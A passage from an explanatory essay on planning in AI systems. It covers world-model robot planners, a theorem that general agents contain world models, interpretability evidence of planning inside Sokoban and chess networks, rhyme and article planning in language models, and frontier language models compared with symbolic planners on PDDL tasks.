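|---|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2* | real arm, pick-and-place with two intermediate pictures | cup 80%, box 65% | 16 seconds per action |
| Zholus and colleagues, largest model | real arm, final picture only | grasp 67%, lift 50%, pick-and-place 27% | several seconds per plan, on several processors |
| Fu and colleagues | goals 100 steps away | 46.2%, up from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs | 32.3 times faster than earlier JEPAs |
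| *Fast-JEPA* | moving a cube, navigating two rooms, pushing a block | 100%, 99.67%, 90% | about 11 milliseconds |

### Errors over long horizons

Prediction errors can grow quickly over a long rehearsal. If every step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by a factor r, the total after h steps is e(rʰ − 1)/(r − 1). With e at 1% and r at 1.2, the error is about 26% after ten steps and 187% after twenty, which makes the prediction useless. The search can make this worse because it picks the sequence with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that one kind of push opens locked doors, the search is likely to find that push.

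Replanning after each action limits the accumulated error, because a new picture replaces the earlier predictions. It doesn't help the robot choose its first action if the reason for that action lies twenty steps ahead. Zholus and colleagues trained their models to continue from their own predictions for ten steps instead of two. Performance on the blocked path improved reliably with more training computation only after this change. The predictor in *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) computes the resulting state directly from the starting state and the list of actions so far, without predicting the states in between. This raised the average success rate and cut the search time from about 33.7 to 16.1 seconds.

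Another remedy is to change the score. The method in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns how far apart two states are in time, and on some tasks uses this instead of the distance between vectors. In the key-and-door task, the robot starts four actions from the goal. Taking the key leaves three, while pushing against the door still leaves four. With a perfect score of this kind, the robot would take the key even if it looked only one step ahead. MuZero's value estimates can have the same effect. Training then does part of the means-ends work in advance, so a better learned score reduces the search needed.

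### A theorem about general agents

The designers of all these systems provided a world model or a way to learn one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent, whatever its design, that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must in a certain sense have learned a world model. They contrast this result with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

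By a world model they mean an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, that the probabilities never change and that every state can eventually lead to every other. The last condition rules out Sokoban, where a bad push can be final. The agent is deterministic and accepts goals that combine smaller ones with "then" and "or", such as reaching the door, turning the key and finding the door open. For every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Its behaviour then determines an estimate whose error satisfies:

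|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If turning the key opens a sticky lock 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 20 percentage points for goals of 10 stages and 6 points for goals of 100 stages.

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices. The robot can raise its left arm and then have the lock open at most k times in ten attempts, or raise its right arm and have it open more than k times, with the door locking again between attempts. The probability of seven or fewer openings is 32%, and that of eight or fewer is 62%, so an optimal robot switches from the right arm to the left when k reaches 8. The procedure subtracts a half from 8 and divides by ten, which gives an estimate of 0.75 using only the robot's first movements.

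This conclusion does not follow for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one, may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best. A robot like Brooks's Allen could therefore do its job without a world model in this sense.

They also tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states. With 50-stage goals, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. These agents planned with explicit learned models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model, but it does not test agents without a separate model.

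### How much of the world the agent must know

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that the theorem's premise is very hard to satisfy. They proved that if an agent is not optimal, and its choices are deterministic and depend only on the goal and the current state, it will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Such an agent cannot keep one failure rate for goals of every length, so the theorem does not guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model of its whole environment.

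Instead, they certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For a certified transition, with δ below a half:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the sticky lock with n at 100 and δ at 0.1, this gives 2.6 percentage points instead of 6. But the certifier needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition qualifies, so the method tests an agent's knowledge of a lock that someone else already understands. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the environment that makes its behaviour look competent. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

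A maze with 625 states had a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent in this maze also planned with an explicit model. It reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes but often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper.

### Extracting a model and using one

Even if the extraction yields accurate probabilities, the agent might not use a model. For example, a robot could have a stored table for the lock that lists "right arm" for every k below 80 and "left arm" for every k from 80 to 100. When it was offered choices about 100 attempts, its answers would imply that the lock opens about 80% of the time, although it only looks them up. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, tables for every possible transition would need only about 200,000 entries.

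The robot must still carry out the goal after raising an arm, but this can take little skill. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. Cifuentes notes that after the first choice, moving at random is enough to achieve the proof's goals as well as possible, because the goals have no deadline. An agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it, and a penalty for taking time might make the extended result false.

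The table arguably represents something about the lock, because the point where its answers change carries information about the lock and guides the robot's first movement. If training put that point there because it tracked the lock, it also meets the two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière took from teleosemantics. But the robot isn't planning, because it doesn't use this representation to predict what will happen if it turns the key. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

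A defender could reply that real agents face too many goals for a table to cover, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with goal length. An agent that handles most of them has to compress its knowledge, and combining a model with search is an efficient way to do that. This argument is a good reason to expect models in very general agents, but it goes beyond the theorem, whose proof needs only a small family of goals.

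For a system like V-JEPA 2, engineers can check whether the agent uses its model by altering the predictor and seeing whether the robot chooses different actions. In an agent without a separate model, such as the Sokoban network, researchers first have to find the relevant activity and then intervene on it. Richens and colleagues worry that this method is circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after an intervention already assumes that the agent has a causal model. This objection is weaker when researchers predict a specific change in behaviour and then check for it.

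## Plans found inside networks that were never given a planner

For some years, the only evidence that the Sokoban network planned was its behavior. It beat MuZero, and it solved more levels when researchers made it stand still for the first few moves, which gave it extra time to compute before acting.

Neither result proves planning. Over millions of training steps, a network can learn many rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into a corner, and these might be enough for good play. Similarly, a chess player can attack two pieces at once with a knight because the pattern looks promising, without working out what comes next. Extra time could help because the network needs several rounds to resolve conflicts between its rules.

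Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for each part of their definition of planning. If the agent forms plans, the network's activity should contain information about the agent's later actions and their results. If the agent evaluates those plans by their predicted consequences, bad ones should disappear or improve before it carries them out. And if the plans guide the agent, changing them should change its behaviour.

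### Reading the plan

Each level has four boxes and four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one moment to the next. It runs through its three layers three times for every move.

Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square, and chose two concepts to look for. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The values depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished playing.

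The main probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for one square. Such a probe has just 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be accurate without learning anything about the plan. The researchers therefore used a score that weights all five answers equally. The probes that read the network's activity scored far higher than the baseline. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the other probes, as one would expect if the network lays out its plan like a map.

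This shows that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses the information. For example, if a robot always fetches the package in the same way, its battery level predicts what it will do next. A probe could learn that connection, but changing the battery reading would not make the robot skip a step.

### Search from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes formed over several internal steps. Some grew forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets until they met, and the network often extended several at once.

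Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the shortest route for a box led down into a corridor. Pushing it there would have sealed the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind the box or reach another box and target. The arrows first followed the corridor, then switched to a longer route that avoided it. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, then one was rerouted to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only some of the time. The researchers designed these levels, so the examples show that the network can revise its plans but not how often it does.

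A more systematic test used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. One box and its target were at the far end of the corridor. A second box was right beside another target, which lay in the only entrance. The tempting first move was to push the second box onto this target, but that permanently blocked the corridor. The agent could solve at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for one, two and three moves to do so when the corridor was 6, 10 and 14 squares long, respectively.

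The delay alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of network passes information mainly between neighbouring squares. Information from the end of a long corridor would take time to arrive whatever the network was computing. The order in which the plan changed is more informative. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the planned path grew backwards from the far box, and the first push changed only when the path reached the entrance.

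GPS and STRIPS also worked backwards from the goal. To reach the far box, the agent must enter the corridor, which requires a clear entrance, so it has to push the near box somewhere else first. As with taking the key in room A, the first push makes sense only because of something several steps later. This is a narrow kind of means-ends analysis. STRIPS could use any operators a programmer wrote for it, while the network has only the links between actions and results that matter in Sokoban, and nobody could simply give it a new one about keys.

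### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them. A trained probe has a vector for each of its five answers, and adding the "never" vector at a square should make the network treat that square as one the agent will never use. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow pointing along the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

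| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box takes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained vectors sent the agent the long way about a third of the time in most conditions, so the comparison was needed to rule out the effect of almost any disturbance, which is sometimes enough. The trained vectors did much better, though the difference was less clear for boxes in the first layer. Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" marks at every move, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an edited plan would last by itself. But they directed the agent only into the start of the long way, and in their examples the network filled in the rest of the route. Richens and colleagues' worry about circularity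 has little force here, because Bush and colleagues predicted one particular route in advance and the agent usually took it.

Some further support came from the first 50 million steps of training, when the network began to benefit from standing still at about the time the probes could first read its plans well.

A replication by AI agents suggests that finding such information is easier than showing what it does. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents had no access to the internet or the original results. Chung had also worked on the original study. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. They did best on the probing results and worse on the interventions, and they missed the search from both ends. The original paper may have been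 in the training data of the language models behind these agents, although other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. They call each position in a layer's list of 32 numbers a channel. They found that the plan can be read directly from 59 of the 96 channels, without a probe. For example, a high value in one channel at a given square means that a box on that square will go right.

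Taufeeque and colleagues also compared edits to these channels with edits based on probes, counting how often each made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers. For box movements, the channel edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases and the probe edits in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They concluded that the probes had also picked up channels that merely vary with the plan. So even a probe whose vectors can steer an agent may not show accurately what the agent uses.

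In another experiment, the researchers erased what the plan channels had stored from earlier moves, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on a plan kept from earlier moves, unlike the robot with the behaviour network, which started afresh each time.

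The routes grow through small sets of weights, called kernels, that the network applies in the same way at every square. Suppose that a box stands on square 1 of a row and its target is square 6, so the box needs a push to the right off each of squares 1 to 5. Let R(x) be the activity that means "a box on square x will go right". A much simplified version of the update is:

R′(x) = R(x) + w·R(x − 1) + w·R(x + 1) + s(x)

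Here w is the strength with which activity spreads to a neighbouring square, and s(x) is the amount the network adds or subtracts because of what is on square x. At first, only squares 1 and 5 are active, square 1 because of the box and square 5 because it is next to the target. The first update spreads activity to squares 2 and 4, and the second spreads it to square 3 from both sides, completing the route. Spreading from the box alone would take four updates. A negative s(6) stops the route from running past the target.

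If square 4 is a wall, s(4) is strongly negative. The same kernels then carry the negative value back towards the box and cancel the route to the right, so a route that starts downwards can replace it. When two routes both work, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. They also tested their account by making the kernels 1.4 times stronger, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

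Activation spread through Pattie Maes's behaviour networks in a similar way. But a unit in her networks stood for a kind of action, whereas activity in the Sokoban network stands for an action at a particular place, so the network can plan to push a box right from one square and down from another. Another difference is that the Sokoban network learned its links in training.

It is debatable whether this amounts to evaluating plans by their predicted consequences. The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push leaves a box and which pushes a wall rules out. But the network does not seem to compare the lengths of complete routes. Each step in training slightly reduced the agent's reward, yet the activity along a route does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the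 agent take the longer of two routes. The network thus rejects routes that would fail, which is enough to meet Bush and colleagues' definition, but unlike the planner in a JEPA system, it does not score the outcomes and pick the best.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The first evidence of this kind from a strong game-playing system came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied only the policy network, which takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. Without search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention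 heads move information between squares.

In one of their positions, White's only winning move is to put a knight where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook on another square. Like the trip to the far wall for the key, the sacrifice looks bad until one considers what it allows. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not, each with a single best line of play. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the rook's checkmate is the third move.

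If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should affect its choice of first move. To check this, researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board with a different best move, copied the network's activity for one square, and pasted it into a run on the original board. Doing this for the third move's square in layer 10 had an effect equivalent to cutting the chance of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the altered one, no other square had as much as a third of that effect on the researchers' scale.

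One attention head in Leela often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that one connection often did more damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These results make it hard to explain Leela's success on the puzzles by how the current position looks alone. However, they do not show that Leela compares different lines of play, and the puzzles were chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead.

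*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only a little better than on an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about evenly divided between two good lines. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared the two lines.

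The two methods gave different results for the opponent's replies. Probes could read the replies from the network, but when Cruz disturbed their squares, Leela's choice hardly changed. The replies may influence the choice more indirectly, or Leela may barely use them. Cruz admits that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be less distinct than they sound, because the Sokoban network also builds its routes by applying simple patterns repeatedly. But Leela still lacks the fairly detailed account that exists for Sokoban of how the patterns add up to a plan.

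In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the parts of a newer Leela network with thousands of simpler components, many of which they could interpret, and traced how these affect each other and the final move. The sets of components that mattered most for each of Leela's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to work on candidate moves in parallel and largely separately.

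One of Lin and colleagues' positions contains a checkmate in one move, but Leela gave it a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When they copied the component for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto the checkmate square, the probability fell to 9.3%, as expected, because a defended square would ruin the attack. The probability rose to 91.7% when they removed one of White's own pawns, even though that pawn had nothing to do with the checkmate. They traced the low initial probability to Leela giving too much weight to defence.

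### The right move, found and then dropped

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same kind of failure in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They passed the activity of each middle layer directly to the part of the network that selects moves, to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 positions, the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. In these positions, Leela would have found the rest of the winning line if given the first move.

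The look-ahead was still working in these positions. The third move's square had an unusually large influence, as before, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In 87.3% of the positions the right line involved a sacrifice, but Leela mostly played a quiet move instead. Another part of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after Leela's choice in 97% of cases.

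Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favored safe moves too strongly. They changed the activity of a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then found the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 positions. This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failure, but the figure probably overstates how often the change recovered a plan that Leela had already completed. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so a network that favors them should do better whether or not it had already found the solution. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 62.4% of those that Leela had solved in a middle layer and then lost, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved.

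Training did not require this caution in these positions. Leela learns to match the results of a search program, and on the puzzles that program put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the right move. Caution usually helps in ordinary games, and it seems to have carried over to rare positions where it does not. Removing the network's last layer would not help either, because that layer raises Leela's playing strength by about 600 rating points.

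So a network can work out what to do and then do something else. Bush and colleagues' third condition, that plans influence the agent, covers two different cases. In the Sokoban network, editing the plan in the last layer usually decided which way the agent went. In the chess positions, the winning line has some influence, because cutting the connection that carries it makes the right move less likely, but other tendencies outweigh it. An intention is supposed to settle what the agent will do, and the line that Leela drops does not, so it is at most a plan that the network considered. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has planned, since rules of thumb can produce good moves and a network that has found the right plan can still play a bad one.

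### Small boards and chosen concepts

Sokoban and chess are closed worlds. Everything relevant is on the board, the rules never change, and no unexpected obstacle, such as a rusted lock, can appear from outside. A network can therefore build the few kinds of link that matter into its weights and use them everywhere. Bush and colleagues found some signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

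The researchers also had to know what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance, and if the probes had failed, the network might still have been planning using other concepts. Jenner and colleagues could test for look-ahead only because chess puzzles come with a known best line. Lin and colleagues' method does not require choosing concepts in advance, but people still have to interpret the components it finds, and some were hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not interpret 21 of their 96 channels.

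Both networks are also easy to search for plans because their designers gave each square its own place in the network. In Leela, the score for a move depends directly on the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, so these were natural places to look for future moves. The plans therefore resemble maps partly because of the design, though their content came from training. A language model has no such layout to search, and neither does a robot whose network mixes the key, the door and the package together in one long vector.

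## Planning in language models

A language model reads and writes words but computes on vectors in between, so a plan could be in the words or in the vectors. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning implicit if the plan is in the model's hidden activity and explicit if the model writes it out. An implicit plan would consist of vectors, so it could be a case of planning without symbols, although vectors can have symbol-like structure. An explicit plan consists of words, which are clearly symbols, but they are outside the network.

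### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could do this by improvising, starting the line with anything that made sense and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

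The researchers trained a second network to redescribe Claude's activity in terms of features, components that are mostly inactive and tend to each respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end, because the "rabbit" features had been activating other features that lead to comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers injected features for a word such as "green" in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

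This is a small case of means-ends planning, since the words "like a starving" are there so that the line can end in "rabbit" and still make sense. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment, because the model and the second network are proprietary.

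### Two conditions for a hidden plan

As with the Sokoban network, a successful probe would not be enough to show that a language model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first, forward planning, is that an internal state stands for a later word and causes the model to write it. The second, backward planning, is that the same state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may have a state for "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That state could meet the first condition, but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

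In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" because of a word it has not written yet. All five models did well when the right article was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest models wrote "a" every time, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some right, and the largest got more than 80% right.

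In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that favour "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model chose the wrong article, multiplying such features by five often corrected it, even in the middle-sized models, but boosting random features did not help. The middle-sized models therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

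One objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer with another test, in which there are five dogs and four leave. The model has to write "there is" before it writes "1", and it is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog" as a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters can work out the number but still produce sentences like "there are 1 dog", getting the later word right without using it to choose the earlier one. The reply is convincing, but these plans reach only a word or so ahead.

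Longer plans were harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. The researchers could switch the larger models to a new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases by editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely, since a model steered towards it reached it about equally often after the new words and after the old ones. The models thus planned forward but showed little backward planning.

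### Where the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and described implicit planning as universal. They used a simpler method, averaging a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracting the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and adding the difference while the model read a new line. This steering worked in every model when they applied it at the last word of the first line. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

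However, changing the activity at the last word of the first line is a weak test of forward planning. The model needs that word to know what to rhyme with, so a model that improvised and looked back at it only at the end of the second line would also switch rhymes. The evidence for backward planning matters more. Maar and colleagues took the second lines that the models wrote, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete the rest. Without the first line, nothing in the text called for a rhyme. All the models still produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it.

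Hanna and Ameisen's test kept the first line and steered the model while it finished the couplet. Because the steering supplies the rhyme by itself, it could mask a small amount of preparation in the preceding words. Maar and colleagues' test can detect a small amount, but a line passes even if the preparation is all in its last few words, as with "bathed in a golden" before "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found features in some couplets that set up short phrases such as "in the night". The two results are therefore probably compatible. Models often prepare a rhyme over the last few words, and less often over a whole line.

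A similar difference explains some of the disagreement about "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different answer shifted the balance between the two articles in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often a model chose the right article without steering. A model that nearly always writes "a" could show a slight shift when steered and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's test.

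Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where in the text a language model plans its rhymes. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied its activity at a single position from one run into the other. They call that position a causally active planning site if the second line then took the other rhyme. They tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and only Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, clearly had such a site at the line break. Copying the activity there in layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63% of its second lines. Up to about layer 30, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme. Five attention heads then moved the rhyme information to the line break, and the last word lost most of its influence.

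In the other models, changing the line break had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the coming rhyme from it. Those models kept using the last word of the first line. Like Brooks's robots with walls, they left the information where it was and used it when needed. A model can rhyme this way without selecting "rabbit" before it writes "like".

The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions for each, so the 63% figure is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%). Using many more lines, Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma-3-27B at the line break, as well as the smaller Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, because a model with 9 billion parameters can be steered at the line break and one with 70 billion apparently cannot.

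Jacopin looked for the Anthropic result in four still smaller models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find it. When he injected a rhyme word at the line break, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. When he replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with another rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He takes this as a sign of where the Anthropic finding stops applying, not as a refutation of it.

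Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different claims. States that control a later rhyme are common, and so is some adjustment of the words just before the rhyme. There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku makes a choice at the line break that shapes the whole line, and some evidence that two Gemma models do too. Nobody has shown that any of these models compares whole lines before choosing one, although the presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku suggests that it had more than one ending available.

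### How many steps fit in the hidden activity

Poems are a poor measure of how far ahead a model can plan, because a model can improvise a decent line. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a puzzle in which improvising doesn't help. In robot terms, several corridors lead away from a hall, and each is a chain of the same number of rooms. The package is in the last room of one corridor. The model receives a jumbled list of which rooms are connected, and must immediately name the first room to enter. All the corridors look alike from the hall, so the model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connections between the hall and the package, for example by working back from the package one room at a time.

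A small network trained from scratch could do this for three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4 managed seven with its written reasoning turned off and only a few examples. The standard was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of corridors. A model trained to write out its path backwards from the target solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 updates to its weights.

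The limit seems to come mostly from the difficulty of finding the method during training. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, yet some trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. In earlier work they cite, small networks trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles learned to handle at least 15 steps without writing anything. So the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed in this test aren't a limit on what vectors can do.

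Other measurements suggest that models usually plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the text of a model's written reasoning from its hidden activity. For the next two steps, the correct continuation was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. The probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Models can still keep track of a distant requirement if it is simple enough. When asked for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope", the model in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) almost always got the length right, and at 24 words its median error was still under four words. It could do this by counting down the remaining words, which takes less planning than choosing a route through a building.

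### From "cannot plan" to beating the planners

Until recently, many researchers held that language models could not plan. From 2022 onwards, researchers tested models on simple puzzles, often in Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The models failed on many of these tasks, and on nearly all of them when the researchers replaced the familiar names with meaningless ones. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a language model could not be reasoning in any principled way by itself, because it uses the same amount of computation on every word, however hard the problem.

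That argument counts against hidden planning of a single answer, but much less against a model that writes before it answers, because the model can write more for a harder problem. For the robot in room A, the model might write that the package is behind the door, that the door is locked, that the key opens it, and that the robot should therefore take the key first. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so the total computation is no longer fixed.

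Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have since overturned the older conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They described each task in PDDL, a standard planning language whose operators have preconditions and effects like those of STRIPS. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best symbolic planner, the competition winner Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with up to 30 minutes per task.

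| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile: paint a floor in a pattern | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: collect samples and pictures on a planet | 16 | 15 | 31 |
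| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 |

These tasks were much harder than the ones in the earlier debate. Tasks in a widely used older test had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, while the new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

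Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini solved every Spanner task, which is encouraging because a spanner, like the key in room A, is useful only for a later step. But the language models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. Gemini was well behind in Sokoban and in Rovers, where several vehicles have to coordinate. In Blocksworld, its written reasoning often followed a well-known method that puts every block on the table and then builds the target stacks. This method works, but it requires less search than finding an efficient plan.

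Newer models have appeared since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures are better treated as a lower bound on what language models can do. A smaller comparison in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in Blocksworld and another domain, while the symbolic planner Fast Downward solved 20 with a limit of five minutes per task. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for symbolic planners, so the size of that gap means little.

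### What the models still lack

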